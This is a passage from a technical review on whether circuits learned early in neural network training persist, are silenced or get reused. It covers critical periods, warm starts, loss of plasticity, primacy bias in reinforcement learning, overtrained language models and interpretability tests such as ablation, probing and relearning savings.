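Pathway B had not lost its plasticity. Kleinman and colleagues showed this by copying an experiment on cats in which a researcher covered one eye and damaged a small area of the other. They blocked B for the first 200 passes and permanently removed one feature from A. Afterwards, B learned only that feature. Pathway A's early circuit had deprived B of a learning signal for the other features, much as a shortcut does to a core feature. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) likewise distinguishes this winner-take-all effect from a loss of the ability to train.

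An early circuit survives here, but it does no harm and no better circuit has superseded it. The complete network computes the same function whichever pathway it uses.

In a second experiment, earlier training did sometimes harm later learning. Kleinman and colleagues trained a three-layer linear network to fill in a 100-by-100 table from 2,000 known entries. The table combined five underlying patterns. When the network had first trained for a long time on a table with ten patterns, it fitted the known entries but filled in the others badly, because it had kept too many patterns. Earlier training on a table with two or five patterns did no harm.

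With 4,000 known entries, the network ended up with exactly five patterns whatever it had learned first. This is probably because a table of this size with ten patterns has 1,900 free values. The network can adjust them to fit 2,000 entries reasonably well without dropping any pattern, but not to fit 4,000. So the early structure persisted only where the later data did not rule it out.

Language models don't seem to develop critical periods by themselves. After early childhood, people find a second language harder to learn and rarely lose their first. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, found neither effect under ordinary training. They reproduced the human pattern by adding a regularizer partway through training to make the model less plastic.

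### Why early weight decay matters for images and late decay for grokking

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks*, treated missing regularization as another kind of early defect. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes and switched weight decay on or off partway. Switching it off after about 100 passes did not raise the test error, but switching it on only after 50 passes raised the error from 5% to 7%, about as high as with no weight decay.

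Golatkar and colleagues also applied decay for only 50 passes. This raised test accuracy by 1.92 percentage points when decay started at the beginning of training, by 1.39 when it started at pass 25, and by 0.24 when it started at pass 50. They conclude that decay steers early training toward regions where most solutions generalize well, and that it matters little which of those solutions the network reaches.

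In the modular adder, by contrast, late weight decay produced the jump in test accuracy. The learning rate, which scales the decay, probably explains part of the difference. Golatkar and colleagues' main schedule cut the rate by 3% per pass. With their settings, a weight that received no gradient would shrink about 500-fold over the first 100 passes but only by about a quarter over the next 100, so late decay in their image classifier was too weak to delete much. In the adder, such a weight would shrink a hundredfold during cleanup alone.

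Golatkar and colleagues got similar results when they lowered the learning rate in steps, but that schedule also weakens weight decay late in training. Their test with a constant learning rate was inconclusive because the networks never became accurate enough.

The tasks also differ, because classifying natural images has no exact rule, like the one for modular addition, that could make memorized answers useless. The classifier's weights still changed when weight decay started or stopped late in training, so it may have lost or gained circuits that didn't affect test accuracy.

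### Starting from yesterday's weights

In a critical period, the early data are defective. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, found lasting damage even when the early data were perfectly good. They trained networks on a random half of a dataset until they fitted it, then continued on the whole dataset. Other networks trained on the whole dataset from random weights. This table shows accuracy on held-out images for networks trained with Adam, the method on which AdamW is based:

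| Network | Images | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet | CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet | House numbers | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Three-layer network | House numbers | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression | CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

With plain gradient descent, the ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.2% from a fresh start and 51.7% from a warm start. The final training losses were similar, so the warm-started networks still fit the training data. Warm starting barely affected logistic regression, whose loss has no separate basins. A few passes over the first half of the data were enough to lower the ResNet's final accuracy.

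Weight decay helped both kinds of network but left a gap between them. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but training then took about as long as from scratch. The final weights in those runs had little relation to the weights at the start of the second round, so these networks had apparently recovered by forgetting what they had learned.

Ash and Adams also measured the gradients during the second round. The new images produced much larger gradients than the old ones, which the network already answered confidently. Their remedy, shrink and perturb, changes every weight θ before the second round:

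θ ← λθ + noise

with λ between 0 and 1. In a network of *L* layers with ReLU neurons and no bias terms or normalization, shrinking the weights multiplies every score by λ^*L*. The ranking of the answers stays the same, but the network becomes less confident, so the old images produce gradients again.

In a three-layer network, λ = 0.6 multiplies the scores by 0.216. If the correct answer to an old image scored 10 points higher than the only alternative, it now scores 2.16 points higher. By the formula used in the bird-and-background example, the image's error rises from 0.00005 to 0.10, a more than 2,000-fold increase. The noise made training faster and improved accuracy further.

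Ash and Adams tested this on a ResNet that received CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 new images. With λ = 0.6, the ResNet matched the accuracy of networks retrained from scratch after every batch and trained much faster. Shrinking only the last layer did not solve the problem.

Warm starts are therefore weak evidence that old circuits do harm by persisting. Shrinking the weights preserves the old solution's answers, at least in the simple case, but removes most of the harm. The old solution seems to do harm because it is too strong for new data to reshape. However, Ash and Adams did not look for circuits, so a warm-started network may still contain memorized answers from its first round of training that a shrunken one later loses.

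### Networks that gradually stop learning

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained a network on a sequence of thousands of tasks, made by pairing ImageNet classes. One task might be to tell cats from houses, and the next to tell stop signs from school buses. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images. Since the tasks stay about equally hard, falling accuracy means the network is learning less well.

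On early tasks, the network got up to 88% of the test images right. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was only slightly above a linear network's, or below it, depending on the learning rate. In another experiment, a ResNet received the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time and kept training on all the earlier ones. At first it did better than networks retrained from scratch, but by the end it was 5% less accurate.

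Plasticity can disappear even when the task stays the same. A simulated four-legged robot got better at walking for about 3 million time steps, and then its performance collapsed. After 20 million time steps, it failed every time.

Dohare and colleagues found that the weights in these networks kept growing, the neurons became more alike, and many neurons became dormant, meaning they almost always output zero. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for every input receives no gradient, so ordinary training cannot revive it.

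Their remedy, continual backpropagation, replaces the least useful neurons during training. It scores each neuron by a running average of

|output| × sum of |outgoing weights|

and now and then picks the neuron with the lowest score. That neuron gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights become zero so that it does not disturb what the network already computes. A new neuron is safe from replacement for a set number of steps, because its score starts at zero. In a layer of 512 neurons, the method replaced about one every 200 steps. This prevented the loss of plasticity in both image experiments.

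Dormant neurons are inactive, and nothing suggests that they still hold an earlier solution. They also differ from the nearly unused neurons in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, which had small outgoing weights but still responded to inputs, so later training could use them. Continual backpropagation in effect turns dormant neurons into neurons like these.

Dohare and colleagues say in their abstract that only methods that keep adding variety to a network can maintain plasticity indefinitely. Their results are less clear-cut: on the ImageNet tasks, a penalty on large weights was enough for the network to keep improving over at least 5,000 tasks, with no added randomness. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, weight decay, which also penalizes large weights, did not prevent the loss of plasticity.

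### Agents that overlearn their first experiences

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from the rewards its actions earn. Many agents store their experiences in a buffer and train on them repeatedly, so they train most on the earliest ones. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how much harm this can do. They let an agent controlling a four-legged robot collect 100 experiences, updated it 100,000 times on those alone, and then resumed normal training. The agent had not recovered after almost a million new experiences.

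An agent that acts badly also collects poor data, which could by itself explain why it fails to learn. To check, Nikishin and colleagues took an agent that had failed because it trained too often on each experience, and gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights. The new agent learned quickly, so the data were good enough, but the first network could no longer learn from them.

The researchers then reset part of the network at regular intervals and kept the buffer. Typical scores rose by 26% on a set of Atari games, and by 31% and 34% for two agents that control simulated bodies. Weight decay and dropout could not replace the resets.

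For the Atari agent, resetting only the last of five layers was enough. The earlier layers must still have been usable, as they were when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of their bird classifiers. But a reset both deletes the old solution and supplies fresh, trainable weights, so we can't tell which of the two the agent needed.

### Language models that are harder to fine-tune

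Developers usually train a language model on a large body of general text and then fine-tune it. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that training longer on the general text can make the fine-tuned model worse. They fine-tuned saved versions of OLMo-1B, a public model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) scored up to 3% lower on instruction following than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on some other tests, even though it had been the better model before fine-tuning. The researchers did not see the effect in a model with 7 billion weights, which they tested up to 3 trillion tokens.

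They traced the problem to increasing fragility. In models with 15 to 90 million weights, the same amount of random noise in the weights did more damage the longer the model had trained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

A two-layer linear network, which learns its strongest features first, shows why this can happen. If noise with variance γ² then hits every weight, having learned a feature of strength σ changes the expected loss by

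(2*d*γ² − σ) × σ

where *d* is the number of inputs. With *d* = 100 and γ = 0.05, the term 2*d*γ² is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, even with the noise. A feature of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06, because it gives the noise another way to do harm and contributes little itself. Long training adds more and more of these weak features.

The model's old abilities become easier to destroy, which is almost the opposite of early circuits becoming entrenched. Performance on the fine-tuning task fell in some cases, so the model may also be losing plasticity.

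Later work suggests that part of the fragility comes from lowering the learning rate during training. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) examines sharpness, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights affect the predictions. A learning rate of η tends to keep sharpness below about 2/η, so cutting the rate tenfold raises that limit tenfold. Sharpness increased during training across the five language models studied. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that penalizing sharpness during training delayed the damage in models with 60 million weights. The peak learning rate and the length of the final decay also affected how much the models forgot.

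Stronger weight decay may help too. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, trained models with different amounts of decay and fine-tuned them on six reasoning tasks. The usual setting is 0.1. Among the values they tried, these worked best:

| Model | Training tokens per weight | Best decay before fine-tuning | Best decay after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
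| Llama-2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the last row, the model with a decay of 0.3 was slightly worse at predicting text than the one with 0.1 but did better after fine-tuning. Han and colleagues call this greater plasticity, but they measure it by the score after fine-tuning, which also depends on what the model had learned beforehand.

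Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) measured learning more directly in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* They trained models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell.

At first, the larger models learned Vietnamese faster after each cycle, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly. This decline started after the first cycle in models with 5 and 12 million weights (excluding those that encode the vocabulary), and after the seventh in a model with 83 million. The delay increased with model size, but less than proportionally.

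Over seven cycles, the 83-million-parameter model trained on about 3,400 tokens per weight, which is a lot, but Llama-3-8B trained on almost 1,900. The decline also appeared when the languages were mixed together throughout training, so it does not require sudden changes of task. The models had dormant neurons and growing weights, but Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues could not identify a single cause.

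### Whether the damage is curable

Dohare and colleagues write that loss of plasticity is "not intrinsic to deep learning", and most of the remedies support this claim. Shrink and perturb largely keeps the network's old answers, and continual backpropagation replaces only neurons that contribute almost nothing. If a network can learn normally again while keeping its old solution, that solution did not cause the loss of plasticity. Large weights, dead neurons and sharp regions of the loss are by-products of gradient descent, and changes to the training method can reduce them.

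Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, conjecture that a network replaces outdated features by the same process that lets it generalize late in grokking. They think this process needs weight updates that are large enough relative to the weights. Raising this relative size, called the effective learning rate, during training improved generalization in grokking, warm starts and reinforcement learning. On this view, an early solution can persist because updates have become too small to replace it, and larger updates would remove it.

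A remedy that works in one setting can fail in another, though, which makes a single cause less likely. A penalty on large weights preserved plasticity on the ImageNet tasks but did not close the warm-start gap or replace resets in reinforcement learning. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues used weight decay and reset the optimizer before each language, but their models still declined. However, they used the usual decay of 0.1, and Han and colleagues got their best fine-tuning results with stronger decay.

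Early training on blurred images is the hardest case to reconcile with the optimistic view that early circuits don't persist. Networks trained this way did not regain normal accuracy after 160 passes over sharp images or with a constant learning rate, and information stayed concentrated in their upper layers. A larger set of sharp images might help, since Kleinman and colleagues' networks, which were trained to fill in missing table entries, lost their surplus patterns once they had enough data. Shrinking the weights just before switching to sharp images would be a more direct test. If accuracy then returned to normal, that would mean the blur had left the network too rigid to learn, as a warm start does. If it did not, the case for a surviving early circuit would be much stronger.

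## How to tell whether an old circuit is gone, silent or still in use

Part of the disagreement over removal, coexistence and reuse comes from how researchers look for old circuits. Accuracy alone cannot settle it, so they mainly use five tests:

| Test | Procedure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Delete or overwrite one part | Whether the output depends on that part | Other parts may make up for the loss, or the network may enter a state it never normally meets |
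| Pruning | Delete everything except the suspected circuit | Whether the circuit can do the job alone | An intact circuit may fail without ordinary background activity |
| Probing | Train a simple reader on the activations | Whether information is present in readable form | The network may not use the information, or may hold it in a form the reader misses |
| Weight swapping | Move layers between checkpoints | Which layers account for a change in behaviour | Layers adapt to one another, so their effects don't add up |
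| Relearning | Retrain on the old material and time it | Whether earlier learning left anything useful | Related skills also speed up relearning, and lost plasticity slows it down |

A silenced circuit may seem absent when tested by ordinary ablation but show up in probing or relearning. This probably applies to the memorizing neurons whose outputs BatchNorm reduced in Doshi and colleagues' networks.

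### Information the network does not use

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property from a network's activations. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared probing with direct intervention in a vision transformer that counted black shapes in simple images. The model had activations for each image patch and for a summary position, and it produced its answer from the summary position. At each layer, Huang and Chang trained a probe to predict the total count from the activations of a patch that contained a shape. They also copied that patch's activations from a run on an image with two shapes into a run on an image with one.

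In the last layers, the probe read the count with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the activations did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly, yet copying the activations changed the answer from 1 to 2. Probing alone would therefore have pointed to the wrong layers. All the experiments used a single network, though the pattern held across 20 pairs of images.

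*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar mismatch, with only weak overlap between the features that mattered most to a probe and those that affected the model's behaviour. A failed probe is not good evidence that information is gone, either, because the information may still be there in a more complicated form. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), for example, describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones did.

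*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a probe can pick up information "leftover" from earlier processing, meaning processing in earlier layers rather than earlier in training. A trained network may compute a feature for every input and never use it, so unused information doesn't necessarily come from a circuit that has since been replaced.

### What a deletion changes

Deleting part of a network can strengthen a signal instead of removing it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 7 on the matching false one, so the neutral value is 6. A true statement puts the activation 1 below neutral, and setting the neuron to zero puts it 6 below. The deletion would then strengthen the signal for "true".

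Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make this point about ablation in general and use it to explain self-repair, in which other parts of a language model seem to take over the work of a deleted one. They had four models judge whether statements were true. In each, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers adjusted this signal by a factor λ, which is 1 normally, 0 at the neutral value and −1 at the value from the matching statement with the opposite answer. Between −1 and 1, a later component's contribution to the correct verdict was roughly

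own + γ × λ

where "own" is what the component contributes without the signal and γ is a fixed number. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the component normally contributes −2, so it works against the correct verdict. At λ = 0 it contributes 1. It looks like a backup that has switched on, although it followed the same rule all along. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a γ that differed reliably from zero, and it was negative in 52 of them. Many of the components were chosen because they promote or suppress words for true and false, so the proportion may be different elsewhere in the models.

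Redundancy is a bigger problem when looking for a superseded circuit. If an old and a new circuit can both do a job, deleting the old one may change nothing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) therefore deletes the main components first, then looks for others whose deletion now has an effect. Nanda and colleagues' excluded loss is similar. It removes the general rule to test whether the network can still produce correct answers from the memorized table.

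Pruning the rest of a network can make a working circuit look as if it is gone. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a circuit that, with all other features removed, performed about as badly as a random set of features of the same size. Restoring the most active 3% of the other features brought back about half of the original signal, and restoring 4% brought back 98%. The same additions did not help the random set, which shows that the circuit was intact and needed only a small share of the other features to work.

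Singh and colleagues found which half of a copying circuit had changed by swapping layers between checkpoints. This method is less straightforward when several layers matter together. *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction* (2026) exchanged the directions of weights between separately trained networks that grok. Exchanging them in any one of three groups of layers moved the final circuit toward the donor's, but exchanging them in all three groups moved it less than exchanging them in the most influential group alone.

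Combining tests helps. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) tests whether training language models to follow cues less often removes the circuit responsible. Overwriting the activations of that circuit's attention heads corrected 60% to 91% of the cue-induced errors that remained after training, while overwriting those of random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The circuit was therefore still in use. For two of the training methods, copying the trained attention weights from a block of layers before the circuit into the original model reproduced 49% to 73% of the improvement. Training had apparently changed the circuit's input more than the circuit itself. Because only attention weights were copied, this test could not locate the change for a method that also trained other weights.

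### Facts that disappear and return

A network's answers can misleadingly suggest that an old circuit is gone. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on two sets of facts about invented people, A and B, and then on new people whose facts overlapped with B but not with A. Recall of A collapsed, partly recovered although the network never saw A again, and then slowly declined. The recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse.

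In a two-layer model where all the new answers lie in one half of the vocabulary, early updates push the internal representations of all facts, old and new, in the same direction, which raises the scores of answers in that half. Suppose an old fact's correct answer is in the other half and scores 5, while the best answer in the favoured half scores 2. If the shift adds 4 to every answer in the favoured half, the model gives the wrong answer, which now scores 6, even though the correct answer still has the highest score in its own half.

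The model's normalization layer also fixes the overall size of each representation, so a larger shared shift shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. The shift stops being useful once the model has learned the new facts individually, so training removes it and the old facts reappear. The later decline comes instead from changes to individual facts that build up over time. Subtracting the shared shift in the transformer eliminated the collapse, which supports this account.

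### Relearning speed

Knowledge that no longer shows in the output may still make relearning faster. Hermann Ebbinghaus studied this effect in human memory in 1885, and psychologists call the time saved "savings". To interpret savings in a network, researchers need to know how fast it would have learned the material for the first time, because training on other material can also speed up learning. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, learning addition could speed up subtraction, which the networks had never learned.

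Zhou (2026) included such controls in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*. Zhou trained a language model with 1.5 billion weights on invented facts, such as that the element of someone called Myrorak is zoridium. For comparison, some copies of the model saw the name and the answer only in separate sentences, and others learned a wrong element for Myrorak. All the copies then trained on the same stream of new facts before relearning the original ones.

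Copies that had learned a fact before needed about 0.7 fewer updates to relearn it than copies that had seen its parts separately. Entirely new facts took nearly four updates, so the saving was about 18%. Copies that had learned a wrong answer had no detectable advantage, which suggests that the saving came from having learned the fact itself, not from practice with the question. The copies had only partly forgotten the facts, but the advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for what they still knew.

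Some methods for making networks forget chosen data leave similar traces. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), networks treated with two such methods were trained again on five of the forgotten examples. They regained 90% accuracy on the forgotten material sooner than networks retrained without that material. Networks treated with another method did not recover in the time allowed.

Savings are evidence that something useful remains, but not necessarily a complete circuit. Training may have broken the old circuit while leaving the weights close to a working solution. Zhou's experiment doesn't locate the stored facts, so it can't distinguish this case from an intact circuit.

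### Class-selective neurons

Studies of class-selective neurons show why the timing of a test matters. These neurons respond much more to one class of image, such as buses, than to others. Researchers had found that deleting them often did little harm. But deletion shows only what happens to a network that trained with those neurons in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, asked instead whether a network needs to learn them. They measured each neuron's selectivity as

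(*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

where *m* is its average activation for its favourite class and *r* its average for the rest. A neuron that averages 3 for buses and 1 for everything else scores 0.5. They multiplied the network's mean selectivity by a chosen strength and added the result to the loss, so that training discouraged selective neurons in every layer except the output.

They trained 20 networks at each penalty strength. For a ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a strength of 1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. At a strength of 3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet20 lost only about two percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity fell twentyfold. Selectivity could have shifted from single neurons to combinations of neurons, but the most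 selective combinations the researchers could find also became less selective.

These results suggest that networks learn more class-selective neurons than they need. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) asked whether these neurons matter at some stage of training. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet for 90 passes through the data. In the early and middle layers, selectivity rose sharply in the first pass, dropped over the next few, and then levelled off above zero. Deleting the most selective neurons in these layers generally did more damage early in training than later. But deleting random neurons did even more damage at every stage, so the network never relied mainly on the selective ones.

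The main experiment penalized selectivity in the early and middle layers at a strength of 20, with five networks in each condition. Networks penalized from the start had substantially lower accuracy on both training and validation images throughout training. Networks penalized only after five passes did almost as well as those with no penalty, and starting the penalty after one, two, three or four passes also did little harm. Selectivity therefore seems to matter most during the first pass.

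The two studies are compatible because their penalties differed greatly in strength. Ranadive and colleagues also tried a strength of 1, the best setting for Leavitt and Morcos, and found that it made little difference whether the penalty began at the start, after five passes or never. Early suppression began to hurt at a strength of 5 and hurt much more at 10 and 20. The milder penalty may have reduced selectivity without preventing the early rise that the network needed. A structure can thus be important early in training and dispensable later, and testing only the finished network would not reveal its earlier role.

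Networks can recover from a lack of selectivity early in training, but slowly. When Ranadive and colleagues lifted the penalty after the first few passes, recovery took more than 20 further passes. The penalty may also have disrupted training more generally. At a strength of 20, a mean selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss, which is close to the loss of 6.9 from guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. But the same penalty did little harm after a single pass, so its size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

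Ranadive and colleagues call the selective neurons in trained networks a vestige of early training. This is plausible but not established. They tracked average selectivity in each group of layers, so the neurons that are selective at the end may not be the ones that were selective at the beginning.

### Following a circuit from formation to the end

A convincing test of persistence would identify a circuit when it forms, follow the same parts through later checkpoints, and intervene on them at the end of training. It would compare the effect with that of deleting similar parts chosen at random. It would also delete the later circuit before intervening on the old one, in case the old one survives as a backup. The checkpoints should continue well past any jump in accuracy. In the weight-swapping study of grokking, the circuits took a median of 1,250 to 1,850 steps after the jump to complete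 90% of their remaining reorganization.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* comes close to such a test for induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. In a Pythia model, deleting three early heads just after they formed lowered accuracy on a pattern-completion test by 10.2 percentage points. At the end of training, deleting them did no more harm than deleting random heads from the same layers. By then, the three heads mostly attended to the first token of the text, whatever it was.

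In another model, OLMoE, one early head's induction score fell from 156 to 1, but deleting the head at the end of training lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, much more than in the random controls. By then, the head was finding earlier occurrences of the current token, which is a step in completing a pattern. Someone who tracked only its induction score would have concluded that it had left the circuit. The study covers only one training run of each model, and final test accuracy was 4% to 5%, so small changes are hard to measure.

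Yao and colleagues intervened on the subject–verb agreement circuit throughout training. They measured how strongly a model prefers the correct verb, then replaced a component's activations with their average and measured how much of that preference disappeared. For the main part of the final circuit in their larger model, the preference fell 78%, from 3.48 to 0.76. They also swapped in activations from a matching sentence with the opposite grammatical number, to see whether the component could control the verb by itself.

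One of the circuit's two early attention heads remained as a weaker channel at the end of training, while the other contributed almost nothing. Many neurons that had sent their signal through the fading head gradually switched to the new main head. But Yao and colleagues tested each head separately, so the faded head could still be a silent backup. Deleting the new main head and then testing the faded head again would help settle this.

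## What survives from early training in large language models

Ordinary text has no complete rule like the one for modular addition. Crude statistics, such as how often one word follows another, stay informative no matter how much a language model learns later. An early circuit that survives may therefore still be useful, or it may be a leftover.

### From word frequencies to copying

Language models usually match the frequencies of single words first, then word pairs, then triples and longer phrases. This fits the general pattern described in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024). *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) divides a language model's training into stages using the model's degeneracy, which is roughly how much the weights can change without changing the loss.

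The public checkpoints of the Pythia models show roughly when the models' predictions follow simple word statistics. Ge, Shu and colleagues found in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) that the predictions quickly approached the true frequencies of single words and word pairs, while the loss fell to about the lowest level that those frequencies alone allow. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) cites work in which the predictions matched the statistics of word pairs and triples most closely around step 1,000 of 143,000, after which the match declined.

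*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measures how much preceding text a model needs to reach 90% of its full performance on a given token. Models first learned the tokens that need little context, then those that need more, and this trend continued steadily past 256 tokens of context.

Copying from context starts early too. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) reports that induction heads, which complete repeated patterns, emerged in most Pythia models soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 950. Ge and colleagues looked at activations in a middle layer. Signals that respond to the preceding token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, but most of those that mark a repeated pattern appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The timing of a stage therefore depends partly on what researchers measure.

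*Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on an artificial language treated broad classes of words as interchangeable early on and predicted sequences they had never seen. They learned the restrictions on this general scheme later, so learning does not proceed strictly from words to phrases.

### Word-pair prediction in a finished model

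After a model's predictions move away from these early statistics, the circuits behind them may still operate beneath later circuits. Single-word frequencies clearly remain. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) finds them encoded along a single direction in fully trained Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia models. In Pythia, this direction formed within a few thousand training steps. It is probably useful, because when a model cannot tell which word comes next, its best guess is based on how common each word is.

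Word pairs are harder to test, because the probability of a pair already contains the frequency of its second word:

log *p*(word | previous word) = log *p*(word) + association between the two

Suppose "York" makes up one word in 10,000 overall but one in 10 after "New". The association term is the logarithm of the ratio between these frequencies, which here is 1,000. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports that probes recovered single-word frequencies best, and recovered association terms much worse than full probabilities. A probe that seems to detect word-pair knowledge may therefore be detecting mostly word frequency.

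Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched for the weights that make word-pair predictions. They froze a trained model and learned a mask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. They trained the mask to make the model's output match word-pair frequencies, with a penalty on the share of weights kept. They did not mask the embeddings or normalization weights.

In Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to a billion weights, about 10 million weights were enough to closely reproduce predictions based on word-pair frequencies, regardless of model size. Chang and Bergen measured the match by comparing surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability given to each actual next token. The subnetworks' surprisals had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with surprisals computed from word-pair frequencies, compared with 0.58 to 0.74 for the complete models. In the billion-weight Pythia,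 a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings reached a correlation of 0.96.

Finding such a subnetwork is weak evidence by itself, because learning a mask is a form of training. Chang and Bergen also found subnetworks with high correlations in models with random weights, particularly when they inserted trained embeddings. Their ablations are more convincing. Deleting the subnetwork from a finished model made it produce incoherent text that repeated one frequent token, while deleting the same number of random weights, with the same distribution across layers, had almost no effect.

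They also trained masks to preserve as much of the full model's behaviour as possible, using an objective that did not involve word pairs. When these masks could keep very few weights, the resulting subnetworks' predictions were closer to word-pair frequencies than to the full model's predictions. In the billion-weight Pythia, one such mask kept 0.93% of the weights and included 38% of the word-pair subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance. The word-pair weights are therefore among the most useful in the model, so they are unlikely to be just a leftover from early training.

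Word-pair subnetworks may persist partly because later computations depend on them. In GPT-2 large, the first layer turns the activations away from a representation of the current token and toward one of the next token. Chang and Bergen measured the rotation needed to map activations to the model's final ones, and found that the first layer reduced it from 70.5 to 46.3 degrees. The word-pair subnetwork produced a similar change by itself, while random subnetworks of the same size produced a much smaller one.

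The subnetwork also changed during training. In the billion-weight Pythia, half a million weights could reach a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000, but only 0.919 at the end. Most of the subnetwork's weights were in the layers of neurons, especially the first, but by the end 17.9% were in attention layers. Chang and Bergen suggest that the early weights had been "partially exapted" for more nuanced predictions, which would be a form of reuse. Biologists use "exapted" to describe a structure that has taken on a new function. However, Chang and Bergen trained a new mask at every checkpoint, so their results are stronger evidence that the function persisted than that the same weights kept performing it.

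### Features that last and features that fade

Other researchers follow features, which are directions in a network's activations that correspond to recognizable properties of the text, such as the presence of a plural noun. They can extract a dictionary of features from each checkpoint, but *Learning to Read Out* (2026) warns that matching separately trained dictionaries is error-prone because they contain partly different features.

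Ge and colleagues avoided this with a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on activations from many checkpoints at once. Each feature has one activation value for a given token, shared by all checkpoints, and a separate vector for each checkpoint. The length of that vector shows how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

Researchers tracked features across 32 snapshots of a Pythia model with 160 million weights and one with 6.9 billion. Some features existed in the random starting weights. These features dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, and most of those were present in more than 60% of the snapshots.

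That figure is higher than it sounds because 20 of the 32 snapshots come from before step 10,000, and 11 of those from before step 1,000. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would appear in only 21 snapshots, or 66%. To exceed 60%, it must appear in at least 20, so it can be missing from only one snapshot after it forms. Most features that formed in the main wave therefore survived almost to the end of training, at least by this measure.

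Around step 1,000 of training, the directions of most features changed so much that the new ones were nearly perpendicular to the old ones. The directions then rotated more slowly, and the final ones still resembled those from just after the change.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, asked when features affect behaviour. They studied Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual model BLOOM, each with about a billion weights, on sentences that test subject–verb agreement. For each feature, they estimated how much deleting it would change the model's preference for the correct verb at three checkpoints, then expressed the three effects as shares of their sum. Some examples from Pythia are:

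| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 53% | 33% | 15% |
| The word piece "man" | 52% | 1% | 46% |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

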